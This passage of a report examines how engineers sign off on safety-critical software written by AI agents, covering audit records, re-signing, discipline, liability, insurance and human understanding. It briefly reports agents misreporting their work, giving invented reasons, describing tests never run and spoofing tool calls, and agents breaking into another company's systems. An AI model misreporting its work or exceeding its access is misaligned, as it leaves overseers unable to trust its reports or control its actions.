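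JFrog has published the format. Kainan and Hershman describe the components and give illustrative examples, but they don't report anyone using the components. Nobody has yet shown that an investigator could reconstruct a decision from such a record.

#### What existing tools keep

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, August 2026, revised September 2026) compares the documentation of four coding agents with the terms of service of seven providers, using 121 archived items. Several providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the AI's output, but Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation they collected that would show whether the user had done so.

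GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review. According to GitHub's documentation, the log doesn't record whether the review was an approval or only a comment, and it keeps the entry for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a change, nobody could establish from the log who had endorsed the change or why.

The approver may not be a person. The coding tool Cursor can assess how risky a change is and approve it if the risk is below a threshold that someone set earlier. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the documented record of such an approval that distinguishes it from a person's judgment. In September 2026, GitHub announced a similar option, which is off by default. A signer who counts approvals as evidence that people read the code should find out whether either option was on.

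Farrag and Saber recommend that platforms distinguish approvals from comments and record that the responsible party formed a judgment before the change went in. They also want providers' terms to name each mode in which the product itself gives the approval. They studied documents rather than what teams do, and they didn't test these recommendations. When they had their findings checked, other readers refuted five of their eight claims that a vendor had left something undocumented, so their broader finding that no tool records the user's check could also have exceptions.

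The sensible period for keeping the record is as long as anyone uses the software, plus the time in which someone could still bring a claim. For a level crossing, that may be decades. New York expects an engineer who reviews other people's work to write a thorough evaluation and keep it for at least six years. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but those logs record the system in operation, and the rule doesn't automatically cover a tool that wrote some other product.

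#### Matching the record to the risk

Keeping a detailed record of every change would be excessive for a program that formats reports. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sorts agents' tasks in regulated industries into three levels, with banking as the main example:

| Kind of code | What people do | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| Functions a regulator singles out, such as approving loans | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve release | Reviewer's name, times, decision with reasons, changes the reviewer made, signed authorization |
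| Other code that affects customers | Approve release | Log of the agent's work, test results, security scans, signed authorization |
| Internal tools | Step in if monitoring finds a problem | Automatic logs, test results, monitoring |

Code moves to a stricter level immediately after events such as a security incident, a change in regulation or an expansion of its scope. To move to a looser level, it needs at least 20 clean releases in a row and approval from compliance staff.

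The records for the strictest level are close to what a signer needs, especially the reasons and the reviewer's own changes, since a reviewer who never changes anything may not be reading closely. But the categories suit a bank better than a railway, because they cover customers, personal data and whether someone can reverse a release, and none of them directly measures whether a fault could kill someone.

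The sorting rules also contain a mistake. Kang intends the strictest level for any task that the system can't classify confidently. But the published algorithm assigns code that directly affects customers to the middle level before it checks the system's confidence, so uncertain cases of that kind never reach the strictest level. A company that adopted the scheme would need to reorder these steps.

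Kang hasn't tried the scheme in a real company, and the bank in the examples is fictional. The estimate that the scheme preserves 84% to 97% of the agents' speed comes from multiplying assumed shares of work by assumed speeds, so a signer can't use it to predict how much keeping the records would slow the work.

#### The agent's own explanation

Session logs contain the agent's stated reasons for what it did, and the signer should treat these as claims to check, even when they sound careful. An agent may give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice, and its summary may describe a test that it never ran. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The investigators found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Those agents were already misbehaving, so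 the figure isn't a general rate, but it shows that a transcript can be false.

The remedy is to look for evidence the agent didn't write. If the agent wrote in the log that the sensor's manual gives a delay of 0.5 seconds, the signer can open the manual. If the agent reports that all the tests passed, the signer can look at the test program's output or rerun the tests. The signer can still use the agent's explanation to find what to check.

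### Signing again after a change

An agent can rewrite a signed-off module in minutes, and the signed statement doesn't cover the new version. Engineering boards have rules for changes to sealed documents. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors requires a description and date for every revision, plus a separate certification if the original engineer wasn't in charge of the change. A digital signature must become invalid if any data in the document changes. In Texas, altering a sealed document without properly notifying the engineer responsible for it is misconduct.

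Every new version of the software therefore needs a new signature, but the amount of work behind that signature varies a lot:

| Change | Proofs and tests | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Someone corrects a comment in the code | Rerun | Confirm that only the comment changed |
| Agents rewrite a module to the same specification | Rerun for the whole program | Confirm that the specification is unchanged; reread any rewritten code that someone read last time |
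| The developer updates the compiler or proof checker | Rebuild and rerun | Check what changed in the trusted base |
| Agents change a requirement or an assumption | Rerun | Read the changed clause and everything that depends on it |
| The railway runs faster trains, with the same software | Rerun after updating the assumption | Check every assumption about the railway |

Rerunning the proofs isn't enough when agents rewrite a module, because the new code can differ in any way that the specification leaves open. If agents regenerated the SSH module, for example, they could swap the same two fields again and every proof would still pass. The signer also needs to repeat the tests against independently written software.

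An increase in train speed is the easiest change to miss because the software file stays the same. Its digest still matches, the digital signature is still valid, and the old proof still passes. But the signed statement no longer applies, because one of its assumptions is now false. No tool that checks only the software can detect this, so the railway needs a named person to tell the signer about changes to the line.

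Approvals can also carry over to code that nobody approved. GitHub can merge a change automatically once it has the required approvals and test results. Farrag and Saber point out that this setting stays on if someone with permission to edit the code, or an agent working on it, adds more changes afterward. One optional setting cancels an approval when the code changes, and another requires approval from someone other than the last person to change it. Farrag and Saber infer that both are off by default, and a team that relies on signatures should turn them on.

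North Carolina has standard wording for an engineer who certifies only the revisions to an earlier document. This is reasonable for a new note on a drawing but risky for software, because a change in one module can break an assumption in another. After ten such certifications, ten people may have signed, but none of them for the whole current program. The signer of a software change should therefore certify the whole new version, relying on earlier reading only for files that haven't changed.

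Proof checkers can rerun proofs unattended, but people have to do the rereading, so it makes sense to collect changes into occasional releases and sign only those. North Carolina lets engineers leave a drawing uncertified if they mark it "Preliminary - Do not use for construction". Developers could label the versions between releases similarly, so that nobody installs one by mistake.

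## Answering for signed work that turns out to be wrong

A signer can word the statement carefully, keep a good record and still be wrong. There are four kinds of consequence, and different people decide each:

| Consequence | Who decides | What they usually need to find | What the signer can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | A licensing board, subject to appeal | A breach of professional duty | The license, for a time or for good |
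| Civil liability | A civil court | Carelessness that caused harm | Money |
| Criminal liability | A criminal court | Usually dishonesty or recklessness | Money or liberty |
| Loss of a designation | The FAA, for a DER | Any reason it considers appropriate | The authority to sign for the agency |

One failure can lead to all four or to none. A board can revoke the license of an engineer who never pays damages, and an engineer who loses a lawsuit may keep the license.

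### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The state appeals court examined the engineers' part in the collapse when it ruled on their licenses in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (Smith, 1988).

Jack Gillum was president of the structural engineering firm G.C.E., and its drawings carried his seal. Daniel Duncan worked under him and was in direct charge of the project. Their design hung the fourth-floor walkway and the second-floor walkway below it from the same six steel rods, which ran from the atrium roof down through both. Havens, the steel fabricator, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of rods instead. One set would hold up the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor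 walkway from it.

The change looks harmless on a drawing, but it doubled the load where the rods met the fourth-floor beams:

```
W = load from one walkway on one connection

one set of rods:   fourth-floor connection carries W
two sets of rods:  fourth-floor connection carries W + W = 2W
```

According to federal investigators, the connection in the original design had 60% of the strength the building code required, and the one in the finished hotel had 31%. If one connection gave way, the others could not hold the walkway up.

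Nobody had designed the connection. Duncan testified that he had meant the fabricator, Havens, to design it, which was common practice. But his drawings looked finished and left out loads that a designer would need, so Havens took the connection as already designed. Hoke (2007), general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), adds that Havens had too much work and passed its detailed drawings to an outside firm, which made the same assumption and did no calculations.

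Duncan had several chances to find the mistake. A technician at G.C.E. asked him about the change of rods, and he replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He assured the architect that the new arrangement was sound, but he had not done all the necessary calculations. He testified that he had done one of them, but it was missing from the firm's records, where it would normally have been.

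The atrium roof also collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, and the owner paid G.C.E. to recheck the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look at every connection in the hotel himself. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, although it had checked only the roof steel.

Gillum had sealed the structural drawings without reviewing the one that showed the connection or making sure someone else had. According to Hoke, Gillum was responsible for about ten engineers, each supervising six or seven projects, and said he could not personally oversee every part of every design. An engineer who signs for the output of many AI agents would be in much the same position.

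#### The argument that others had designed it

Missouri's licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard 27 days of evidence and issued a 442-page decision against the engineers, and the board revoked both men's licenses and the firm's certificate. The appeal court upheld the revocations in 1988 but struck out one finding of misconduct against Gillum, about the false assurances over the atrium, because the board had not included it in the complaint.

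The engineers argued that the profession customarily left such connections to the fabricator. Gillum testified that he could not accept responsibility for the fabricator's drawings because he had no authority over its employees. The court rejected both arguments. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the whole project unless he attached a sealed statement listing the documents he vouched for and disclaiming the rest. Gillum had attached no such statement, and custom could not override the statute.

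The court also held that Gillum could not delegate this duty, which made him answerable for Duncan's failures as well as his own. It treated his refusal to accept responsibility as a further sign of gross negligence. An engineer who seals a program and then blames the agent that wrote it would be making a weaker version of Gillum's argument, since the engineer did have authority over the agent.

Missouri disciplines engineers for gross negligence, which the court accepted as meaning "conscious indifference to a professional duty". An honest oversight by a careful signer should not meet that standard. But the court added that the care required rises with the danger, so an oversight in a payroll program may be gross negligence in an infusion pump. Other states discipline engineers for less. California's *Business and Professions Code* allows discipline for "any negligence or incompetence",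 so a signer who misread one clause of a specification might be disciplined there but not in Missouri.

Engineers can also be disciplined when nobody is hurt. Smith wrote that the walkway engineers were open to discipline whether or not the walkways fell, because they had breached their duty by the time their design went into the building. A board could apply the same reasoning to an engineer who sealed a pump's software without reading its specification, even if the pump had never failed.

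It is less clear how a board would deal with an agent in Duncan's place. The commission found Duncan grossly negligent and held Gillum responsible for that. An agent has no professional duty, so it could not be found negligent in the same way, and a board would probably charge the signer directly with failing to supervise or check. The Missouri Supreme Court's judgment in *Bird v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers, Professional Land Surveyors* (Wolff, 2008) gives some support for such a charge. The engineer in that case had thoroughly checked and modified an architect's plans before sealing them, and the board suspended him for three years because he had not supervised the architect. The court overturned the suspension because an engineer may take responsibility for another licensee's work. But it said that an engineer who seals work by unlicensed people must have supervised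 them directly, and an agent has no license.

Gillum's professional society, ASCE, was divided over how much he was to blame. Its conduct committee recommended expelling him, but the board considered him "vicariously responsible", not grossly negligent, and suspended his membership for three years.

### Engineers disciplined over AI output

Web and news searches found no engineer whom a licensing board has disciplined for signing AI output, so there may not be any yet. This is weak evidence, because each board keeps its own records and many cases get no publicity. The Maryland Board of Professional Engineers' *Disciplinary Actions*, for example, lists an engineer who sealed work with a lapsed license and several who missed their continuing education.

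Engineering boards punish engineers for vouching for work they have not reviewed. Gilbert (2026), in *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*, reports that in January the US Virgin Islands board suspended two engineers for six months. One had let the other use his seal on land surveys he had neither reviewed nor supervised. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Discipline Notice Chungmo Chung P Eng* concerns an engineer in British Columbia who signed and sealed a landslide assessment statement without preparing the assessment that provincial guidelines required. The regulator decided his penalty in June 2026. Both boards acted without a rule about AI, and they would not need one to discipline an engineer who sealed agent-written code without reading it.

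### What has happened to lawyers

Lawyers are the closest comparable group with a record of being disciplined over their use of AI. They sign what they file in court, and an AI model may give them citations to documents that do not exist.

Brian Mitchell, a patent attorney representing a maker of firearms accessories in a dispute over ammunition magazines, filed a chart arguing for particular meanings of ten terms in two patents. The chart cited the patents' written descriptions 22 times and the patent office's file on them 26 times. According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, only two of the 22 citations to the descriptions were real, and none of the 26 to the file were.

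Mitchell told the judge in April 2025 that he had uploaded the documents, asked the AI to confirm that its quotations were verbatim, and asked it to double-check its work. He got assurances both times. He then gave the results to a different AI, which "compounded the problem". He admitted in Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025) that he had not properly checked the citations against the documents himself. The opposing lawyers found the first errors.

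Mitchell lost his leading role in the case. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the US patent office publicly reprimanded him in August 2026. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) is about the second AI's failure, which is a warning to any signer who plans to have one model review another's specification. Mitchell's checks were all of the same kind, and none involved opening the file.

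A lawyer who misleads the court about using AI can expect a harsher penalty. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended the immigration lawyer Mike Singh Sethi for six months for filing a brief containing AI-fabricated material and then making false statements about his use of AI. The Board of Immigration Appeals matched the suspension. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (Mullane, 2026), which the board made a precedent on October 1, it rejected his argument that a duty to disclose or verify AI use would protect the public well enough. He also disputed that he had knowingly misled the court.

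An engineer disciplined by one regulator can also face discipline from another. In August 2025, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) listed a formal reprimand for an engineer whose violations included failing to promptly report discipline elsewhere.

People on a team can be penalized for a colleague's error even when the colleague takes responsibility for it. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) describes a Kansas patent case in which one lawyer took responsibility for citations that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined him $5,000 and two of the other lawyers $3,000 each.

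#### Where the comparison fails

Mitchell could have checked all 48 citations against the documents in four hours, at five minutes each, and got a definite answer for every one. This makes it easy to say what a careful lawyer should have done. An engineer has no comparable reference for checking whether the specification of a level crossing is right. The engineer has to work out what people meant and what they forgot to mention, and may work conscientiously for a week and still miss the case of a car stopped on the tracks.

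Lawyers also have opponents who are paid to find their mistakes. Mitchell's mistakes were discovered within days of the other side first looking at two of the terms. Nobody has the same incentive to attack a signed specification, so a mistake in one may be discovered only through an accident.

Unlike Mitchell, the engineer has a proof checker, which rejects any step that an agent invents. But the checker doesn't check whether the specification is right, and an engineer who asks a second AI about that and then signs has done roughly what Mitchell did.

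These cases mostly show what happens to signers who skipped an easy check, such as opening the manual that an agent cited, or who lied about it afterwards. We therefore can't conclude from them that a board will punish every signer whose specification proves wrong.

### Criminal charges and lost designations

A mistake in signed work is rarely a crime, but a false signature may be. At the time of the Hyatt case, Missouri made it a misdemeanor for engineers to seal plans that neither they nor anyone under their immediate personal supervision had prepared, even if the plans contained no errors. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a federal crime, so a DER who certifies having examined data they never opened risks prosecution as well as losing the designation.

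Long prison sentences tend to be for fraud. Engineering New Zealand's *Complaint upheld against JB Hall regarding consenting concerns* describes a man who signed documents in the names of chartered engineers without their knowledge. A court sentenced him to four and a half years on 112 charges of forgery. In some countries, a signer who ignored a known danger could also be prosecuted for very serious negligence if someone died.

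The FAA can end a DER's designation even if nothing has failed, but the DER may still hold an engineering license, because revoking it is a separate decision for a state board. An independent safety assessor often has no designation to lose, and the penalty may be that nobody hires the assessor again. Public criticism can have that effect without any formal discipline, as it presumably did for the people named in the Nimrod Review.

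### One overdose under two rules

An injured person who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, they need to prove only that a product was defective and that the defect injured them.

Suppose a manufacturer sells the infusion pump, AI agents wrote its software, and an outside engineer signed for it. A patient's limit is 5 milligrams. A nurse means to enter 2 but enters 20, which is exactly the kind of slip the limit is there to stop. The software stores limits in tenths of a milligram, but the keypad sends requests in whole milligrams:

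```
limit:     5 mg, stored in tenths    = 50
request:  20 mg, sent in whole mg    = 20
check:    20 ≤ 50                    → request allowed
```

The motor also works in whole milligrams, so the patient gets four times the limit. The theorem about the dose is still true, because 20 is less than 50.

#### The claim against the engineer

Most claims against design professionals are for negligence, according to vLex's *Section 8 Existence of Duty and Burden of Proof* (2005). The patient would have to show that the engineer owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it. The usual standard is the ordinary skill another professional would use in similar circumstances, as vLex's *Section 11.3 Negligence* (2016) explains for Missouri.

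The patient's lawyer would ask who confirmed the units and whether anyone tried an excessive dose on a real pump. If nobody did either, the engineer will probably lose, because one test with a request of 20 and a limit of 5 would have exposed the fault. The engineer has a reasonable defense if a colleague ran that test, it passed, and the manufacturer later changed the keypad without telling anyone.

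Many cases would fall between these, and the court would then have to decide what a competent engineer does with agent-written software, with hardly any settled practice to compare against. Expert witnesses could honestly disagree about whether reading none of the code was careless, and they would be judging after an accident had shown where to look.

Some claimants have argued that the seal itself creates a duty to anyone the work injures. vLex's *Section 13 Alternate Theories of Liability* notes that they often cite the Hyatt judgment. That judgment is weak support for the argument, because the court stressed that it was ruling on licenses, not on a civil claim, in which the claimant must also prove damage and its cause.

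#### The claim against the manufacturer

Under strict liability, the patient would sue the manufacturer because the pump allowed a dose above its own limit and the overdose caused the injury. It would not matter that the manufacturer hired a good engineer who worked hard.

The engineer does not usually face this kind of claim. US courts have generally applied strict liability only to those who make or sell products, and negligence to professional services. The two kinds of claim can be hard to tell apart, because courts in many US states decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. For the pump, that question is easy to answer, because using the same units throughout would have been safer.

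#### Whether a proof or a disclaimer helps

| Fact | Negligence claim against the engineer | Strict liability claim against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| The proof passed | Evidence of care over the comparison, but not over the units | Little help, because the pump is still defective |
| The engineer took every reasonable precaution | Normally defeats the claim | Makes no difference |
| The signed statement excludes the units | May narrow what the engineer took on | Does not bind the patient |

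A proof could even hurt the engineer's case. If the signed statement called the pump "formally verified" without saying what the proof covered, the patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital relied on the statement and dropped its own checks.

A disclaimer works best between the people who agreed to it. If the engineer told the manufacturer in writing that nobody had checked the units, the manufacturer can hardly complain later that the engineer didn't check them. The patient never saw that statement. It might still help show that the engineer never took on the task of checking the units, but it would also prove that the engineer knew nobody had checked them. If the engineer also knew that an unchecked unit could kill a patient, and signed the release anyway, the disclaimer might leave the engineer worse off than having none. It is more sensible to have somebody check the units than to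 rely on a disclaimer.

### Who else may pay

Individual signers seldom have enough money to compensate a badly injured person, so claimants look for a company to pay. An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, so an employed signer usually doesn't have to pay the damages. But the signer can still be disciplined, for example by losing a license, and the employer can't take that penalty for them. This gives some force to the complaint that signers become scapegoats.

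The customer who operated the system may also face a claim. In *Kenton v. Hyatt Hotels Corp* (Supreme Court of Missouri, 1985), the plaintiff sued the hotel company over the walkways, which it had not designed.

#### The EU's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes the software's maker much more clearly liable. It counts software as a product, whether built into a pump or downloaded, and holds manufacturers strictly liable for death, injury and some damage to property and data. Member states must bring it into national law by December 9, 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

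If another company supplied the defective software as a component, the patient can claim against that company as well as the pump's manufacturer. Neither can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the patient. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, which matters if agents rewrite the software every month. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

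Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer that kept no record of what its agents did may struggle to rebut these presumptions. Manufacturers have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the pump's manufacturer could not use it because one test would have revealed the mismatch.

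Signing alone does not make the engineer a manufacturer under the directive. But a manufacturer that has paid the patient may try to recover the money from the engineer under their contract, and the limits in the signed statement could matter a great deal in that claim.

#### The AI supplier

It is less clear whether the patient could claim against the company whose model wrote the code. If the pump ran an AI model while treating patients, the model would be a component and its supplier could be liable for a defect in it. But when a coding agent writes the pump's software, only the agent's output goes into the pump. The supplier could cite a recital in the directive that says mere source code is information, not a product. The patient could reply that the finished program is a product and that the supplier's service produced it. No court seems to have settled this.

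The manufacturer could instead sue the supplier for breach of contract. That claim may fail, since several suppliers' terms make the user responsible for checking the output, as Farrag and Saber found.

Regulators have begun to act against AI companies directly, at least in medicine. In the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the state's medical board accuses the company behind Character.AI of practicing medicine without a license and asks a court to stop the alleged practice. An engineering board might bring a similar case against a company that advertised an AI as an engineer, but winning would not compensate anyone injured by the AI's work.

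### Insurance

Professional liability insurance usually pays for an engineer's negligence, including the cost of defending a claim. It commonly excludes dishonesty and any promise that goes beyond ordinary professional care. A signer who guarantees that a program has no defects may therefore have made a promise the insurer won't cover.

Insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for claims arising from any use of AI, to go in professional liability and some other policies. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026, but those are for general liability policies, which typically don't cover professional mistakes. It is unclear how many engineers' policies now contain an AI exclusion, or how a court would interpret one when an agent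 wrote the code and a person approved it.

Professional policies usually cover claims made while the policy is in force, even if the work is older. An engineer who signs in 2026 with full cover could therefore have no insurance for an accident in 2029 if they renew in 2028 on terms that exclude AI. Before signing, the engineer should tell the insurer in writing what the agents did and ask whether the policy covers it, then ask again at every renewal for as long as anyone uses the software.

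## Judging how much the signer has to understand

Courts and licensing boards can hold a signer accountable for agent-written software even if the signer did not understand it. Whether that is fair, and whether anyone should have relied on the signature, depends on which parts the signer did not understand.

### Code, proof, specification and evidence

Someone who understands the code can explain how the program produces its output, and someone who understands the proof can follow why its steps establish the theorem. Understanding the specification means knowing what the program must do, what it is free to do, and why those requirements suit its users. Understanding the evidence means knowing what the proofs, tests and reviews establish, what they assume, and how the software could still hurt someone even if they are all correct.

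A person can understand one of these without understanding the others. A programmer may be able to explain every line of the infusion pump's code without knowing whether 5 milligrams is a safe limit, while a pharmacist may know the safe limit but be unable to read the code. Of the four, the proof is the safest for the signer not to understand.

Suppose an engineer spent two weeks on the specification for the pump and then signed for its software. Agents wrote the code and the proof, and the engineer read neither. One clause requires the pump to resume delivery within 60 seconds of a battery change. The engineer chose that figure because the hospital's doctors said a pause that long was harmless with the drugs on the pump's list. A year later a nurse changes the battery, the pump pauses for 50 seconds, and the patient's blood pressure collapses. The inquiry asks the engineer why the pump waited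 so long, and the engineer doesn't know. The pump waited because the code rechecks every stored setting before it restarts the motor.

### Blame without knowledge or control

It seems unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. He thought that with machines that learn, there would increasingly be nobody who met both conditions. One of his examples is an elevator that keeps adapting to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, which the manufacturer could not have predicted. He also discussed programs written by other programs, where the human creator doesn't know the exact code and can't check it for errors.

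Matthias used the term "trivial solution" for having an expert verify a machine's output and take responsibility for it. He was discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. If an expert could check every diagnosis, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. Sign-off has a similar problem, because a signer who has to understand everything an agent writes loses much of the time the agent saved.

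But the pump is easier to predict than the elevator. Its program doesn't change after release, and people can read it, test it and prove things about it. The engineer knew that the pump might pause for up to 60 seconds, though not that it would pause for 50. The engineer also had full control over whether to sign the release. Matthias allows for this in a footnote, saying that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. So it may be fair to blame the engineer for approving a 60-second pause without good reason, even if it's unfair to blame them for the agent's decision to recheck the settings.

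#### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for keeping people responsible for what a machine does. They were thinking mainly of weapons that select their own targets, but they meant the conditions to apply more widely.

They call one condition "tracking", which requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people behind it. They give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A specification can have the same kind of flaw. The pump that delivers nothing never exceeds its limit, but staying under the limit was only part of what people wanted.

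The other condition is "tracing". At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, or be in a position to. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when everyone means well. Programmers who know a weapon's limits assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon. Something similar could happen if an AI supplier knows where its model tends to go wrong but the engineer who signs does not.

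Tracing doesn't require anyone to have read the code. The engineer knew that the pump could pause for 60 seconds, saw that this might matter to a patient, and asked the doctors. If the hospital later started using a faster-acting drug without telling anyone, the engineer understood enough at the time of signing. If that drug was on the original list and the engineer never asked about it specifically, the engineer didn't understand the possible effects well enough, and reading the code would not have fixed that.

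Signers also can't use avoidable ignorance as an excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check beforehand whether the aircraft's automatic systems will let the pilot do what is right in an emergency, and that designers have a duty to make such checks possible. By the same reasoning, an engineer who accepts 20,000 lines of code the day before release can't complain that there was no time to understand them.

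### The signature as a role

People routinely sign for complicated systems they don't fully understand. Structural engineers rely on analysis software, and programmers rely on compilers they have never looked inside. One could therefore argue that a signature mainly makes one person answerable for the release, and that this person will take more care because their license is at stake. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) similarly describes engineers as keeping responsibility for agent-written software by overseeing the work and owning the outcome, while agents assume none.

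*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) offers the best philosophical support for this view. It argues that people can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, or even being able to understand the evidence, if they have good reason to think that someone else has it. Its main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data, and one group spent about 60 more analyzing roughly a third of the data. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number. If the paper contains knowledge, then either a person can know something without having the evidence, or only the group knows it.

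An engineer who relies on doctors for the length of a safe pause is in much the same position as those physicists. But Hardwig adds that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. No person has followed the pump's proof, so that chain ends with the proof checker. This is probably acceptable, because the checker's kernel went through every step and people have good evidence that the kernel works. By contrast, if an agent had picked the 60 seconds in the specification and the engineer had accepted it because it looked normal, nobody in the chain would have had any reason to think the pause was safe.

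Hardwig also accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or covering for colleagues. So before relying on the developer's staff, a signer should ask what they could lose by reporting a problem.

The comparison with compilers is weaker than it looks. People trust popular compilers and Lean's kernel because both have been widely used, but the pump's code is new and nobody else has run it.

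The larger problem with treating a signature as a role is that a person can fill it while understanding almost nothing. A company could pay someone to sign 200 releases a week, and that person could sincerely accept responsibility for all of them. After an accident, investigators would know whom to punish but not why anyone had thought the software was safe. The threat of punishment may make signers more careful, but it doesn't help them work out what to check.

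### Understanding what could go wrong

A better standard is for the signer to understand the claim, the evidence for it, and how the claim could be false even if the evidence looks good. The signer can then leave the code to the agents and the proof to the checker, unless the claim depends on someone having read the code.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a fault that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants did not fix the fault in 43 of the 71 usable cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

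Most participants had made some effort to check:

| What participants did | Cases, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Looked into a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed two more faults in other ways. The largest drop-off was between checking something and checking something relevant. One program should have subtracted refunds from a member's total charges, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal this. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. This test requires no knowledge of the code, only the thought that the program might handle refunds incorrectly.

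Knowing more about programming did help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants also improved after seeing their results for the first three tasks, fixing 28% of the hidden faults in the first round and 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often in both rounds, but in the second more of the checks were relevant and participants interpreted the results better. Some of this improvement may have come from practice.

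The tasks were small, had low stakes and included no proofs, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort for that reason. A professional signer should do better. Even so, the experiment supports Dissanayake and colleagues' conclusion that leaving final approval to a person does not by itself make that person meaningfully responsible.

#### What the engineer has to be able to answer

When the inquiry asks why the pump waited, it is asking several questions at once:

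| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| What made the pump wait for 50 seconds? | The code, which investigators can read and rerun |
| Why did the agent write it that way? | The session log, if there is one and it is accurate |
| Why was a pause of up to 60 seconds acceptable? | The engineer |
| Was it acceptable with this patient's drug? | The engineer and the doctors |

The engineer must be able to answer the last two, because they concern the judgment behind the signature. An engineer who can answer them has a reasonable defense despite being unable to answer the first. (A licensing board may be stricter, since some states expect engineers to answer detailed questions about every engineering decision.)

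Timing a battery change with a stopwatch would have raised the question of whether the restart needed to take so long, without anyone reading the code. Someone who read the code and saw the pump recheck every setting might have asked the same question, and the engineer might then have tightened the clause.

Other hospitals also need to know quickly whether to stop using the pump. An engineer who can't explain the code should therefore make sure before release that someone else can investigate it.

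### Whether an AI's explanation can fill the gap

The engineer could ask an AI model why the pump waited. This can work well because people can test the answer. If the answer is that rechecking the stored settings caused the wait, someone can remove the recheck from a test pump and see whether the wait disappears. The engineer then knows something about the code without having to trust the model.

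*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) proposes that an AI agent should count as an engineer only if it can justify its decisions and support accountability and oversight. Those justifications would be useful, but a person would still have to judge them. For example, the agent might justify rechecking the settings by saying that a power loss could have corrupted them. That is a sensible reason to recheck, but it doesn't show that a patient can tolerate the wait.

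Explanations are riskier before the signature, when the signer wants to finish. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, and help most when following the explanation is easier than doing the task and people have a reason to look closely. In Spatola's own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agent that explains every module to the signer could have the same effect.

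A signer can reduce this risk by predicting what a module does before asking for the explanation. If the prediction and the explanation differ, the signer has found either a misunderstanding or a fault. The inquiry may learn why the pump waited from an explanation given after the accident, but the engineer decided to sign without it.

### The case against relying on a signer

Requiring a signature may do harm if the signer takes the blame for a system that other people control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest person.

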